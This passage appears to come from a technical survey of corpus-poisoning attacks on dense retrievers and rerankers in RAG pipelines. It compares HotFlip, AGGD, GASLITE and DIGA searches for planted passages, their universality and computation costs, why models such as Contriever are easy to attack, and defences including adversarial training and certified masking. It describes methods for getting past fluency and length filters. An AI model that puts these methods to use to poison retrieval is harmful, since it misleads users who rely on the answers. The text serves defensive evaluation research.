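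| Queries to reach | Passages planted | Queries for which a passage reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | All, on all nine retrievers |
| Unseen queries on one topic | 10 | More than half on average, on six retrievers |
| Unseen queries on any subject | 1 | 0% on most retrievers |
| Unseen queries on any subject | 100 | 5–20% on most retrievers |

The general passages were fitted to about 25,000 queries, so a shortage of queries can't explain the weak results in the last two rows. Passages filled with sample queries did even worse, and none of them reached the top 100 for a new query.

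### One passage for each group of queries

Zhong and colleagues introduced the method that most later work uses to cover many queries:

1. Encode every training query as a vector.
2. Sort the vectors into as many groups as there are passages to plant. The k-means algorithm does this by assigning each vector to the nearest group average, recomputing the averages, and repeating.
3. For each group, start from a random passage of 50 tokens and run random-position HotFlip for 5,000 steps, using only that group's queries.
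4. Add all the passages to the collection and run the test queries, which the search has not used.

The groups don't always correspond to topics. One group from Natural Questions was about basketball. Another included questions about lakes in New York, judges on the Supreme Court and the strength of an earthquake in Japan, which have little in common except that their answers are numbers.

Li and colleagues reran the original code. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions test queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. The original figures are in brackets.

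| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.1 (84.2) | 97.2 (98.1) | 99.2 (99.4) |
| Contriever-MS | 48.4 (0.5) | 84.0 (52.5) | 96.0 (80.9) |
| ANCE | 1.0 (1.0) | 14.3 (14.7) | 34.5 (34.3) |
| DPR (four datasets) | 0.0 (0.0) | 7.0 (10.6) | 24.4 (28.3) |
| DPR (Natural Questions only) | 0.0 (0.0) | 1.3 (3.8) | 7.0 (18.8) |

A single passage works across a wide range of queries only against the Contriever models. On ANCE, 50 passages together reached about a third of the queries. Each passage's group contains 2% of the queries on average, so a typical passage may have reached about a third of its own group and almost no other queries. The set works on unseen queries, although no single passage in it is universal.

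Using more passages makes each group smaller and the questions within it more alike. With 500 passages, or about 270 training questions per group, Zhong and colleagues got passages into the top 20 for at least half the test queries on every retriever. Those 500 passages made up less than 0.02% of the collection.

All six Contriever-MS results, three on each dataset, are higher in the reproduction, so the typing error that Li and colleagues suspected can't explain the whole mismatch. On MS MARCO, at least one of 50 passages reached the top 20 for 95.3% of queries, compared with 34.9% in the original paper. A different version of the model or the code seems a more likely cause.

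The MS MARCO results are also less precise than they look. Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries, but their five results from single runs with 50 passages (97.7%, 95.3%, 25.6%, 11.6% and 4.7%) are all multiples of 1/43 after rounding. Su and colleagues' MS MARCO results follow the same pattern. Both teams therefore probably tested on only 43 queries, so one query changes the success rate by 2.3 points. Natural Questions, with 3,452 test questions, is the better guide.

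### Is k-means a good way to group queries?

For vectors of length 1, k-means is designed to maximise the average similarity within groups, giving larger groups more weight. This is a sensible choice because it raises the limit $\sqrt{c}$ for each passage. But k-means does not account for how similar a passage must be to reach the top ten, and it assigns every query to a group, including queries that no passage is likely to reach.

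Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that the task resembles the set cover problem. Each passage covers the queries for which it would reach the top ten, and the attacker wants to cover as many queries as possible with a fixed number of passages. They argue that finding the best solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

A practical alternative is to greedily pick the vector that covers the most queries, remove those queries, and repeat. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the query vectors themselves as candidates and compared this approach with k-means and several other grouping methods. They skipped the token search and assumed it would find a passage whose vector exactly matched each group's average, which let them test large numbers of passages.

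K-means did best overall, and leaving out the 5% of queries that fitted worst brought no general improvement. With fewer than 100 passages, the greedy method did better on some retrievers, by about half a percentage point on MiniLM. That gain is small given that the method requires access to the collection to find the score of the tenth-ranked passage for every training query.

### Why the size of the collection matters

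The high success rates that Su and colleagues report come from samples of 10,000 passages, while Li and colleagues used all of Natural Questions. The table compares the two teams' results for a single HotFlip passage.

| Retriever | 10,000 passages | 2.7 million passages |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91.1% | 80.1% |
| Contriever-MS | 58.4% | 48.4% |
| ANCE | 65.7% | 1.0% |
| DPR (four datasets) | 5.4% | 0.0% |
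| DPR (Natural Questions only) | 2.0% | 0.0% |

To reach the top 20, a passage had to outrank all but about one in 134,000 of the others in the full collection, compared with one in 500 in the small sample.

The competition in the small sample was also weaker. A random 10,000 of the 2.7 million passages would include a correct answer to only about one question in 220. Unless Su and colleagues added the answers separately, their adversarial passages competed almost entirely against text unrelated to the question.

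The attack on Contriever weakens little in the larger collection because its adversarial passages usually outrank everything else, coming first for 83.8% of queries in the small sample. On ANCE, HotFlip passages came first for only 8.7%. First place among 10,000 passages is roughly equivalent to the top 20 among 200,000, so even a collection 20 times larger, still far smaller than Natural Questions, would probably have cut the ANCE result from 66% to about 9%.

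### Do the passages work on queries from other fields?

Su and colleagues took passages optimised on Natural Questions or MS MARCO queries and added them to five collections from other fields. The table shows how often one AGGD passage reached the top 20.

| Test queries | Contriever: from Natural Questions | from MS MARCO | ANCE: from Natural Questions | from MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FiQA) | 64.9% | 86.5% | 6.3% | 18.0% |
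| Medicine (NFCorpus) | 46.8% | 52.6% | 37.7% | 69.8% |
| General questions (Quora) | 73.9% | 86.9% | 77.7% | 91.1% |
| Scientific papers (SCIDOCS) | 21.1% | 23.2% | 9.8% | 31.9% |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 22.9% | 29.1% | 6.8% | 30.3% |

The passages fitted to MS MARCO did better in 24 of the 25 combinations of retriever and test set, including those for Contriever-MS and DPR. Su and colleagues suggest that this may be because MS MARCO has more training queries. That is unlikely for a single passage, since the average of 132,803 query vectors is already very stable. The kind of query is a better explanation, because the average of MS MARCO's general web searches may be closer to queries on finance or medicine than the average of questions about Wikipedia is.

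Planting more passages also helped. On FiQA, ten AGGD passages fitted to MS MARCO reached ANCE's top 20 for 37% of queries, compared with 18% for a single passage. But these tests used at most 10,000 passages per collection, and the medical collection has only 3,633, so the ANCE results could fall sharply in a larger collection.

Zhong and colleagues used full collections but tested only Contriever. They also checked whether the passages worked simply because the new queries resembled some training queries. For each test query, they found the nearest of the 50 training groups and planted only the passage made for that group.

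| Test queries | Size of collection | All 50 passages | Nearest group's passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 95.3% | 76.3% |
| FiQA (finance) | 58,000 | 94.1% | 74.0% |
| SCIDOCS (science) | 26,000 | 76.1% | 28.6% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 9,000 | 69.6% | 22.2% |

On Wikipedia questions, the passage made for the nearest group of training queries was nearly always enough. On scientific queries, more than 60% of the successes needed a passage made for another group, so resemblance to the training queries can't be the main reason those attacks succeeded. The two smallest collections had the lowest success rates, though they should have been the easiest to attack. For Contriever, the field of the queries seems to matter more than the size of the collection.

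Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that passages optimised on MS MARCO worked on other datasets, especially FiQA and SciFact. They suggest that varied training queries help an attack on a narrower field. The size of the collection could equally explain this result. SciFact has only 5,183 passages, so if they planted the same 100 passages there as in MS MARCO, those passages made up about 2% of the collection instead of 0.001%.

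### Attacks without real queries

An attacker may not have any of the users' queries. Li and colleagues tested this case by grouping the collection's passages, instead of the queries, with k-means. For each group, they searched for an adversarial passage whose vector was very similar to the group's average passage vector. This method assumes that queries lie close to the passages that answer them, which retriever training is supposed to achieve.

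On ArguAna and FiQA, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection's size put at least one of them in the top 20 for more than 80% of queries on both Contriever models. The attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a stronger and more recent retriever, even when the planted passages amounted to 0.5% of the collection's size.

These percentages are very few passages because the collections are small. For ArguAna, 0.01% is about one passage, and for FiQA it is about six. ArguAna is also unusually favourable to the attack because its queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, slightly longer than its documents, so the documents are a good substitute for the queries. About one passage fitted to ArguAna's documents did better on Contriever than the 50 passages Zhong and colleagues had fitted to Natural Questions queries. The attack still worked on FiQA, where queries average only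 11 words, so the queries don't have to resemble the documents this closely.

An attacker can also invent queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model write 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask, and optimised ten passages on half of them. The passages promoted a fictitious phone and reached the top ten for 76% of the remaining questions, in a collection that included all of MS MARCO. However, the same language model wrote both halves, so real buyers' questions might differ more from those used for optimisation.

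Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, used sample queries to hide documents from retrievers built on language models. Their attacker knows neither the users' queries nor the retriever. A language model writes sample queries about the document, and a GCG search on a stand-in model looks for ten tokens that lower the document's similarity to whichever sample query is closest. Between steps, the program changes the sample queries to bring them closer to the document, so that the search optimises the tokens against harder queries.

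The share of relevant documents found in the top 50 fell from 44.2% to 37.5% on Qwen1.5-7B, the most affected of seven retrievers, and by between 0.4 and 4.2 points on the others. Increasing the number of sample queries from five to ten strengthened the attack, but increasing it to 15 sometimes weakened it.

How the attack handled queries seems to have contributed little to the result on Qwen1.5-7B. A simpler version, which added up the similarities to fixed sample queries, left the average at 44.2%. Changing the queries during the search and concentrating on the closest one lowered it to 43.4%. The rest of the drop came from comparing the stand-in model's word embeddings instead of its final vectors. Each set of tokens was specific to one document, so these triggers were general across queries but not across documents.

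"Query-independent" can mean different things. Bigdeli and colleagues apply the term both to AGGD, which fits its passages to training queries and tests them on new ones, and to the continuous-space method of Li, Lupart and colleagues, which uses no queries. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) instead varies how much of the query the attacker knows, from no words to two words, four words or the whole query, and reports what share of the query's usable words each level reveals. A similar scale of query knowledge would make it easier to compare attacks that work from real queries, invented queries or documents alone.

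### What should a test of universality include?

The test queries must be separate from those used in the search. Near-duplicates of the search queries should also be removed from the test set, because a random split can put one phrasing of a question in the search set and another in the test set. Keeping whole groups of similar queries out of the search would be stricter.

The trigger needs to be tested on queries from a second field, because a random split only shows that it works on more queries of the same kind. The collection should be full-size, or the paper should at least report how often the trigger comes first in the smaller one. There should also be enough test queries. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is nearly eight percentage points with 43 queries and less than one point with 3,452.

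Using one retriever is not enough either. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) optimised adversarial documents on training queries, tested them on new queries, and found that the attack's success varied substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the number of documents planted.

When an attack plants several passages, the results should show what each one achieves alone. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful measure for attacks on groups of queries, in which an attack succeeds at level $\alpha$ if the document rises in the ranking for at least a share $\alpha$ of the group. Applying this measure to each passage across all the test queries would distinguish one universal passage from 50 that each serve 2% of users.

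None of these experiments tests a single passage on queries from another field in a collection of millions. Zhong and colleagues used large collections but 50 passages, and Su and colleagues used single passages but small collections. There is even less evidence for cross-encoders, since Wang and colleagues reported no results on separate test queries. They could easily have checked this by searching for a trigger on the MS MARCO queries and testing it on the ClueWeb09 queries with the same ranker.

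## How much computation does the search need?

A well-written program can build a 50-token adversarial passage for a dense retriever in minutes on one GPU. By a rough estimate, the same number of exact tests would take about 11 hours on a BERT cross-encoder and more than a year on a listwise LLM reranker. The difference comes mainly from model size and how much text the model has to reprocess for each candidate token.

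### A cost model

Each step of a search computes a gradient and then tests some candidates exactly. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $B$ the number of inputs in the batch and $n$ the number of exact tests per step. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass. Counted in forward passes, the total is therefore

$$\text{cost} \approx T \times B \times (3 + n).$$

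With 100 tests per step, the gradients account for only about 3% of the computation. The table leaves out the batch size and compares the number of exact tests at each search's usual settings.

| Search | Steps | Tests per step | Exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-position HotFlip, 50 tokens | 5,000 | 100 | 500,000 |
| AGGD, 30 tokens | 2,000 | 150 | 300,000 |
| GASLITE, 100 tokens | 100 | 2,560 (128 at each of 20 positions) | 256,000 |
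| Beam search, 5 tokens | 1 sweep | 420 | 420 |

The beam search uses 20 candidates per position and a beam width of five, as in the earlier example.

The beam search takes more computation than it appears to, because on a cross-encoder every test covers the whole batch. With 32 pairs of query and document, one sweep takes 13,440 runs of the model. Testing every candidate on all 2,000 demotion pairs in Wang, Lyu and Anand's ClueWeb09 experiment would take 840,000 runs per sweep.

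### Why the type of ranker matters so much

A dense retriever encodes each candidate passage once and compares the result with stored query vectors, which takes only 768 multiplications per query. A cross-encoder has to process every query-passage pair, and a listwise LLM reranker has to process the whole list again for every query.

A common rule of thumb is that a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. The table applies this rule to one exact test on 64 queries, assuming 110 million parameters each for the dense retriever and the cross-encoder, and seven billion for the listwise model.

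| Ranker | Text to process | Operations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | one passage of 50 tokens | 11 billion | 1 |
| Cross-encoder | 64 pairs of 100 tokens | 1.4 trillion | about 130 |
| Listwise LLM reranker | 64 lists of 2,000 tokens | 1.8 quadrillion | about 160,000 |

In the fast HotFlip program by Li and colleagues, a step takes about 0.06 seconds, so 5,000 steps take five minutes. Multiplying by the relative amounts of computation gives about 11 hours for the cross-encoder and a year and a half for the listwise model. Storing the model's computations for the text before the trigger, which is the same for every candidate, could shorten the listwise search. Even so, the computation required may be one reason why published searches on listwise models optimise a trigger for one product and one request.

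The dense retriever saves computation across queries but not across documents. An adversarial passage is a single document, so each candidate needs one encoding. A universal trigger that has to work in 64 existing documents changes all 64 vectors, so each candidate needs 64 encodings. If the search pairs each of ten documents with 64 queries, the dense retriever needs ten encodings per candidate and the cross-encoder needs 640 runs.

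### One gradient in place of many

The fast program uses the shortcut described earlier, which treats a batch of queries as a single average query. It works for gradients too, because a dot product is linear. Let $\bar{E}_q$ be the average vector of the $B$ queries in a batch, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of slopes that describes how the passage vector $E_p(a)$ changes with the embedding at position $i$. The average gradient over the batch is

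$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{q} \nabla_{e_i}\big[E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(a)\big] = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{q} J_i^{\top}E_q(q) = J_i^{\top}\bar{E}_q = \nabla_{e_i}\big[\bar{E}_q^{\top}E_p(a)\big].$$

The matrix $J_i$ depends on the passage but not on the query, so it can be factored out of the sum. One gradient for the average query vector therefore equals the average of $B$ separate gradients. The same argument applies to cosine similarity if the program first scales every query vector to length 1.

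Li and colleagues used this shortcut and batch processing to cut the average time for a 50-token passage from four GPU-hours to 15 minutes on an NVIDIA L40. The search takes only five of those minutes, at 0.06 seconds per step. The other ten were probably spent on preparation, such as encoding and clustering the training queries, which an attacker needs to do only once for a set of passages.

Counting forward passes suggests that the shortcut explains only a small part of the speed-up. Suppose the old code computed 64 gradients separately and encoded each of the 100 candidates once. Counting each gradient as three forward passes, a step would take 64 × 3 + 100 = 292 passes, with most of the time spent on gradients, as Li and colleagues observed. Computing a single gradient reduces the total to 103, making the step less than three times faster. The rest of the gain probably came from batch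 processing, since a GPU can encode many short passages together in little more time than one.

The faster code, whose single passages varied so much between runs, averages the query vectors of one batch at a time. It could instead average the vectors of all the training queries once and use that average at every step, as Ben-Tov and Sharif do with their sample queries. This would remove the noise from changing batches without adding computation to each step.

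A fixed average query vector doesn't work with a nonlinear loss. Suppose there are two queries, each with an anchor that scores 1. One candidate passage scores 2 on both queries, and another scores 4 on the first and 0 on the second. The average query vector gives both passages a score of 2, but their average logistic losses are 0.31 and 0.68. The first passage is therefore better, and the program needs the separate scores to calculate that.

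On a dense retriever, this adds little computation because the separate scores are only dot products and the gradient can use the weighted average described earlier.

On a cross-encoder, the shortcut fails even with the plain mean score. The network mixes the query's tokens with the document's from its first layer, so the slopes differ for every query and no common factor can be taken out of the sum. Averaging the queries' word embeddings wouldn't help, because the score for the averaged query differs from the mean of the individual queries' scores.

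### More steps or more candidates?

Su and colleagues ran searches with 30, 60, 90 and 150 candidates per step on three retrievers. Larger candidate sets generally gave higher success rates. But the number of steps seems to have stayed the same, so the largest set probably required five times as many exact tests as the smallest. If so, the experiment shows that more computation helps, but not whether testing more candidates per step works better than running more steps with the same computation.

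A budget of 500,000 tests allows 5,000 steps with 100 candidates each or 50,000 steps with ten each. The second option needs an estimated 25% more computation, because it computes ten times as many gradients, and it loses much of the benefit of batch processing. It lets the program update the passage up to ten times as often, but with only ten candidates the program will often miss the best swap at a position.

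The value of extra steps also depends on the retriever. On ANCE and both versions of DPR, the searches by Su and colleagues had levelled off by 2,000 steps, although the correct passage still outscored the adversarial one for many validation queries. On Contriever, the search was still improving at that point, even though the correct passage scored higher for only about 20% of queries. Extra steps would therefore have helped most on Contriever, which was already the easiest model to attack.

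Li and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1,000 to 20,000 on Contriever-MS, using Natural Questions. More steps generally helped, especially with a single passage rather than a set of 50. The set had little room to improve because its success rate was already about 95% after 5,000 steps, compared with 45% for the single passage. At 0.06 seconds per step, going from 5,000 to 20,000 steps adds 15 minutes for one passage and 12.5 hours for 50.

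### One universal trigger or one per query?

Finding a universal trigger takes more computation than finding a per-query trigger, but the attacker only has to do it once. On a cross-encoder, a sweep over a batch of 32 pairs takes 32 times as much computation as a sweep over one pair. If both searches need the same number of sweeps, the universal trigger takes less total computation once the attacker has more than 32 pairs to cover.

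On a dense retriever, a universal search takes almost no more computation than a search for one query, because the target is a single vector whether it represents one query or the average of 100,000. For two or more queries, the universal search therefore takes less computation than searching for each query separately.

This comparison assumes that a universal trigger works as well as separate ones, which it usually doesn't. Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query passages never failed on their own query. On most retrievers, their sets of 100 general passages reached an average of 3.5 to 14 queries per passage, out of about 7,000 queries in total. The general passages therefore still reach more queries per passage, and they also work on queries that nobody has asked yet. Separate passages are more reliable for a few valuable queries known in advance.

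Computation adds up quickly when an attack needs many passages. The 500 passages that Zhong and colleagues used against the more resistant retrievers would take 2,000 GPU-hours at four GPU-hours each, or at most 125 GPU-hours in total with the faster code. Li and colleagues ran the 50-passage attack only once with the original code, because five runs would have taken 1,000 GPU-hours for each retriever and dataset. An attacker also has to repeat the search for each new retriever, because passages made for one almost never worked on another in Li and colleagues' tests.

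### Are gradient-free searches faster?

Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes and can save hundreds of them. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, a HotFlip step with 30 candidates took the equivalent of about 33 forward passes, including the gradient. The random search that matched it needed 900, about 27 times as many.

A more sophisticated gradient-free search can do better than random replacement. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a genetic algorithm called DIGA. It relies on the fact that, in dense retrievers, word order hardly affects a text's vector and a few words account for most of it.

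1. Give each token in the collection an importance score using TF-IDF, a standard formula that favours words that are frequent in one text but rare elsewhere.
2. Create 100 passages by sampling tokens, with important ones more likely to appear.
3. Measure each passage's similarity to the average query vector.
4. Keep the best 10% and pick parents for the rest, favouring passages with high similarity.
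5. Cut pairs of parents at a random point and swap their tails.
6. Replace some tokens at random, choosing unimportant ones more often.
7. Repeat from step 3 for 200 generations.

DIGA builds 80% of the passage this way and fills in the rest with an ordinary genetic algorithm. It needs the vectors that the retriever produces, but not the retriever's weights.

On four datasets, HotFlip took 6.5 to 9.3 times as long as DIGA and used 6 to 10.5 times as much GPU memory. The experiments ran on four NVIDIA RTX 3090s. To save time, Wang, Wang and colleagues cut HotFlip to 500 steps with 50 candidates each, which is 25,000 exact tests, or a twentieth of the usual number. DIGA's main stage tests about 20,000 passages, so the two searches did similar numbers of tests. Most of the time difference must therefore come from how the programs ran them.

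The HotFlip baseline used the settings of Zhong and colleagues, including batches of 64 queries, and probably their slow code. If the 16-fold speed-up by Li and colleagues applied here, HotFlip would take about half as long as DIGA.

HotFlip also found better passages in most tests, despite its reduced budget. On a medical collection of 3,600 documents, a single HotFlip passage reached the top 20 for 58.8% of queries, compared with 10.8% for DIGA. With 50 passages, HotFlip did better on three of the four datasets, while DIGA did better on the fourth, a set of scientific papers, by 20.3% to 14.3%. DIGA is useful to an attacker who can't compute gradients, but the experiment doesn't show that searching without them saves time.

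### Training a network to write the text

Li, Lupart and colleagues compared their continuous-space attack with a stronger baseline, the fast HotFlip code, running both for 3,000 steps on the same NVIDIA L4 GPUs. Their attack took an average of 117 seconds per document across six datasets, while HotFlip took 448.

The new method was 1.4 times faster on Quora, where documents average 11 words, but 5.6 times faster on the financial dataset FiQA, where they average 132.

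These times exclude the training of the reconstruction network, a large BERT model trained for five epochs on all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. Each retriever needs its own reconstruction network. Assuming HotFlip tested 100 candidates per step and both programs used the GPU equally well, the training took about as much computation as 1,400 HotFlip searches. An attacker would have to make roughly 2,000 documents for one retriever before the new method saved any computation.

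Developers who want to train a retriever to resist attacks may well need that many. Li, Lupart and colleagues fine-tuned a retriever called SimLM with 7,000 adversarial documents as negative examples, which reduced the attack's success rate by a relative 7.9% on average. At the average times above, generating the documents would take about 230 GPU-hours with the new method and 870 with HotFlip. Training the reconstruction network would add about 180 GPU-hours to the new method's total, which would still be less than half of HotFlip's.

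## Why do some rankers resist the search?

A search that works against Contriever for most unseen queries has almost no effect on DPR or Dragon+. A dense retriever's resistance seems to depend partly on how long the search can make a passage's vector. Training also matters, and some of the apparent resistance comes from weak searches.

### Long vectors

A retriever that scores by the dot product computes

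$$E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(p) = \lVert E_q(q)\rVert\,\lVert E_p(p)\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A passage can therefore score higher by pointing closer to the query or by having a longer vector.

Li and colleagues measured the embedding norms of the passages from their attack on ArguAna, which used no queries. On Contriever, adversarial passages had a mean norm of 8.51, about five times the 1.69 of normal passages. On Dragon+, the means were 70.87 for adversarial passages and 65.65 for normal ones, a difference of 8%. They suspect that this smaller gap is why Dragon+ is harder to attack, but they call the link an intuition and leave testing it to future work.

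A two-dimensional example shows why length helps. Query A is (1, 0) and query B is (0, 1).

| Passage | Vector | Dot product with A | With B | Cosine with A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer to B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Short compromise | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Long compromise | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The long compromise passage ranks first for both queries under the dot product, but for neither under cosine similarity. Length doesn't help with every query, though. For a query at (−1, 0), the passage scores −3.5, and lengthening it further would lower the score.

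Cosine scoring removes the benefit of length, but it doesn't protect queries that lie close together. Suppose query B is (0.8, 0.6) instead, and the best real passage for each query has a cosine of 0.9. A passage halfway between the queries has a cosine of 0.95 with both, so it ranks first for both at any length.

Suppose the best real passage has a cosine of 0.9 with the query and an embedding norm equal to the measured average for real passages. An adversarial passage with the average norm for adversarial passages could beat it with a cosine of 0.18 on Contriever, but would need 0.83 on Dragon+.

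A search that maximises the dot product tends to produce long vectors whenever it succeeds, so the norms alone don't prove the explanation. Ben-Tov and Sharif provide a better test. They discarded every passage whose vector was longer than the longest genuine one, which removed their GASLITE passages from Contriever-MS. When they added a length penalty to the loss, the new passages got past the filter but reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries on the target topic. Without the filter, a single ordinary GASLITE passage had reached the top ten for all of them. On this model, length seems to account for most of the attack's success, although Ben-Tov and Sharif expect a better-tuned search to lose less.

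Every retriever that Li and colleagues tested uses the dot product, so it can't be the whole explanation. The models may also differ in how much a search can lengthen their vectors. Contriever averages the vectors of all the tokens in a passage. In ordinary text these partly cancel out, but a search can choose tokens whose vectors point the same way. Dragon+ uses the vector of one special token at the start, and BERT's last layer rescales that vector to a fairly constant length. This explanation would fit the measured norms, but neither team tested it.

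### Crowded vectors

Vector length can't explain differences between retrievers that use cosine similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif found E5 consistently easier to attack than MiniLM when they targeted queries on one topic. E5's vectors are also much closer together. Before optimisation, their passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.685 with the target queries on E5 and 0.016 on MiniLM.

A simple model suggests why crowding might help an attacker. Suppose every vector has length 1 and combines a part shared by all texts with an individual part, and that unrelated texts have an average cosine of $c$. If the individual parts of a query and a relevant passage have a cosine of $r$, the full vectors have a cosine of $c + (1-c)r$. A passage with only the shared part has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with every query, so it beats the relevant passage whenever

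$$r < \frac{\sqrt{c}}{1+\sqrt{c}}.$$

If we use the two measured cosines as rough values of $c$, this threshold is 0.45 on E5 and 0.11 on MiniLM. The shared part alone would therefore beat many more real passages on E5 than on MiniLM, if a search could find text that produces it.

Later results only partly support this idea. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* ran HotFlip on eight retrievers and compared crowding with attack success on seven of them, leaving out Contriever because of its long vectors. The correlation was 0.91 on MS MARCO, but there was no significant correlation on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. Even on MS MARCO, 50 attack passages reached the top 20 for at most about 10% of queries on any of the seven retrievers.

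The same study trained a small Qwen3 retriever to spread its vectors out. The average cosine between documents in the finance collection fell from 0.801 to 0.139 without any loss of retrieval quality. But the retriever was no more consistent when users misspelled or reworded their queries. The study doesn't report how well it withstood adversarial passages, and it is still unknown whether spreading out the vectors would stop a token search.

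Larger models in the Qwen3 family were generally harder to attack. On HotpotQA, the success rate of 50 passages fell from 25.1% on the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.0% on the 8-billion-parameter one. GTE was the most resistant retriever, and HotFlip's passages never reached its top 20 on any dataset. Nobody knows why, partly because GTE's developers haven't published the details of how they trained it.

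### Training on attacked documents

Training can change a model's resistance even when its architecture and scoring rule stay the same. Further training on MS MARCO, for example, made Contriever much harder to attack with a single passage.

Perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT), from Liu and colleagues, trains a reranker specifically to resist attack. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

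The first part is an ordinary ranking loss that trains the model to rank relevant passages above irrelevant ones. The second part compares the model's ranking of a clean list with its ranking of the same list after an attack replaces words in some passages with synonyms. It needs no relevance labels, because the clean ranking serves as the target.

Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the second part. One measures the KL divergence between the two sets of scores, and the other two use the listwise losses ListNet and ListMLE. They tested each version on 1,000 MS MARCO queries. For each query, they attacked nine passages that started between ranks 11 and 100. The table gives the results for BERT. MRR@10 is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if that passage is outside the top ten.

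| Training | MRR@10, clean lists | MRR@10, attacked lists | Attacked passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| With random synonym swaps | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, KL divergence | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2% |
| PIAT, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training made the model more robust but slightly worse at ranking clean lists. PIAT avoided this decline, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the extra unlabelled passages it can learn from. The trade-off returned when they changed $\lambda$. Too much weight on the ordinary loss greatly reduced robustness and barely improved ranking, while too little did the reverse.

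The experiment covered only synonym swaps, so it doesn't show whether PIAT would resist a trigger. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a BERT reranker trained on examples of PAT triggers. PAT's top-10 success rate, apparently the share of attacked documents that entered the top ten, fell only from 29.3% to 26.8%, which corresponds to a drop from 12 successes to 11 out of 41. The same training helped much more against pasted queries, whose success rate fell from 92.9% to 57.1%.

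### Does certified robustness cover added tokens?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a ranking as certified if an attacker cannot use any permitted changes to move a document from below rank $K$ into the top $K$.

One certified defense makes many copies of a document, replaces words in each with random synonyms, and averages the ranker's scores for the copies. An attacker who swaps synonyms changes only some of the possible copies, which limits how far the average can rise. If the score gap between ranks $K$ and $K+1$ exceeds that limit, the ranking is certified.

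On MS MARCO's long documents, this defense certified BERT's first place for 15.5% of queries and its top ten for 3%. It also lowered MRR@10 from 0.443 to 0.364. The guarantee covers only word swaps from a synonym list that the defender knows, so it does not cover added tokens.

RobustMask hides a random share of the words in each copy instead, so its guarantee holds for any replacement word. But the proof compares the two texts position by position and assumes they have the same length. A word added at the front moves every later word by one place, so nearly the whole document would count as changed. Cutting the same number of words from the end, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did in their tests, doesn't solve this. The guarantee could cover a trigger that overwrites the first five words, but not one inserted before them.

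The proof also appears to contain an error. Suppose an attacker changes $R$ of a document's $T$ words and each copy leaves $k$ words visible. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}.$$

The average score can rise by at most $\Delta$ times the average score of those copies. For a 50-word text with five words changed and five left visible, $\Delta$ is 0.42. The published bound also multiplies by the probability of one masking pattern, about one in 2.1 million, although $\Delta$ already accounts for that probability. The claim that over 20% of top-ten candidates withstand changes to 30% of their text depends on this bound, so it is probably far too optimistic.

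In tests against actual attacks, whose results don't depend on the proof, hiding 60% of the words cut the top-10 success rate from 92.9% to 33.3% for pasted queries and from 29.3% to 14.6% for PAT. Ranking quality on clean MS MARCO lists barely fell.

Universal triggers might survive masking better. With 60% of words hidden, only about 1% of copies keep all five trigger tokens, but the average copy keeps two. If each token changes the score independently, as BERT's demoting tokens may do, much of the effect would remain.

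### Defences for dense retrievers

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a defence that splits each document into fragments, encodes them separately and averages their vectors. This dilutes a trigger that sits in one fragment. But on a dot-product retriever, a fragment whose vector is five times the usual length could still outweigh four normal ones.

*ProGRank* (2026) computes gradients from the retriever for each query and passage, and uses them to adjust the passage's score before reranking. It leaves the documents and the retriever unchanged, and can use a stand-in model when the deployed retriever isn't available.

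Simple filters give less protection once an attacker plans for them. Ben-Tov and Sharif got past a filter for improbable text by adding a fluency term to their loss. In *SilentRetrieval*, lightweight filters alone didn't stop the attack. The most effective approach combined defences at the retrieval stage with defences in the language model that writes the answer.

### How defenders can use the search

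Faster searches make it practical to train retrievers on adversarial passages as hard negatives, irrelevant texts that the model scores highly. The experiment on SimLM suggests the gain may be modest.

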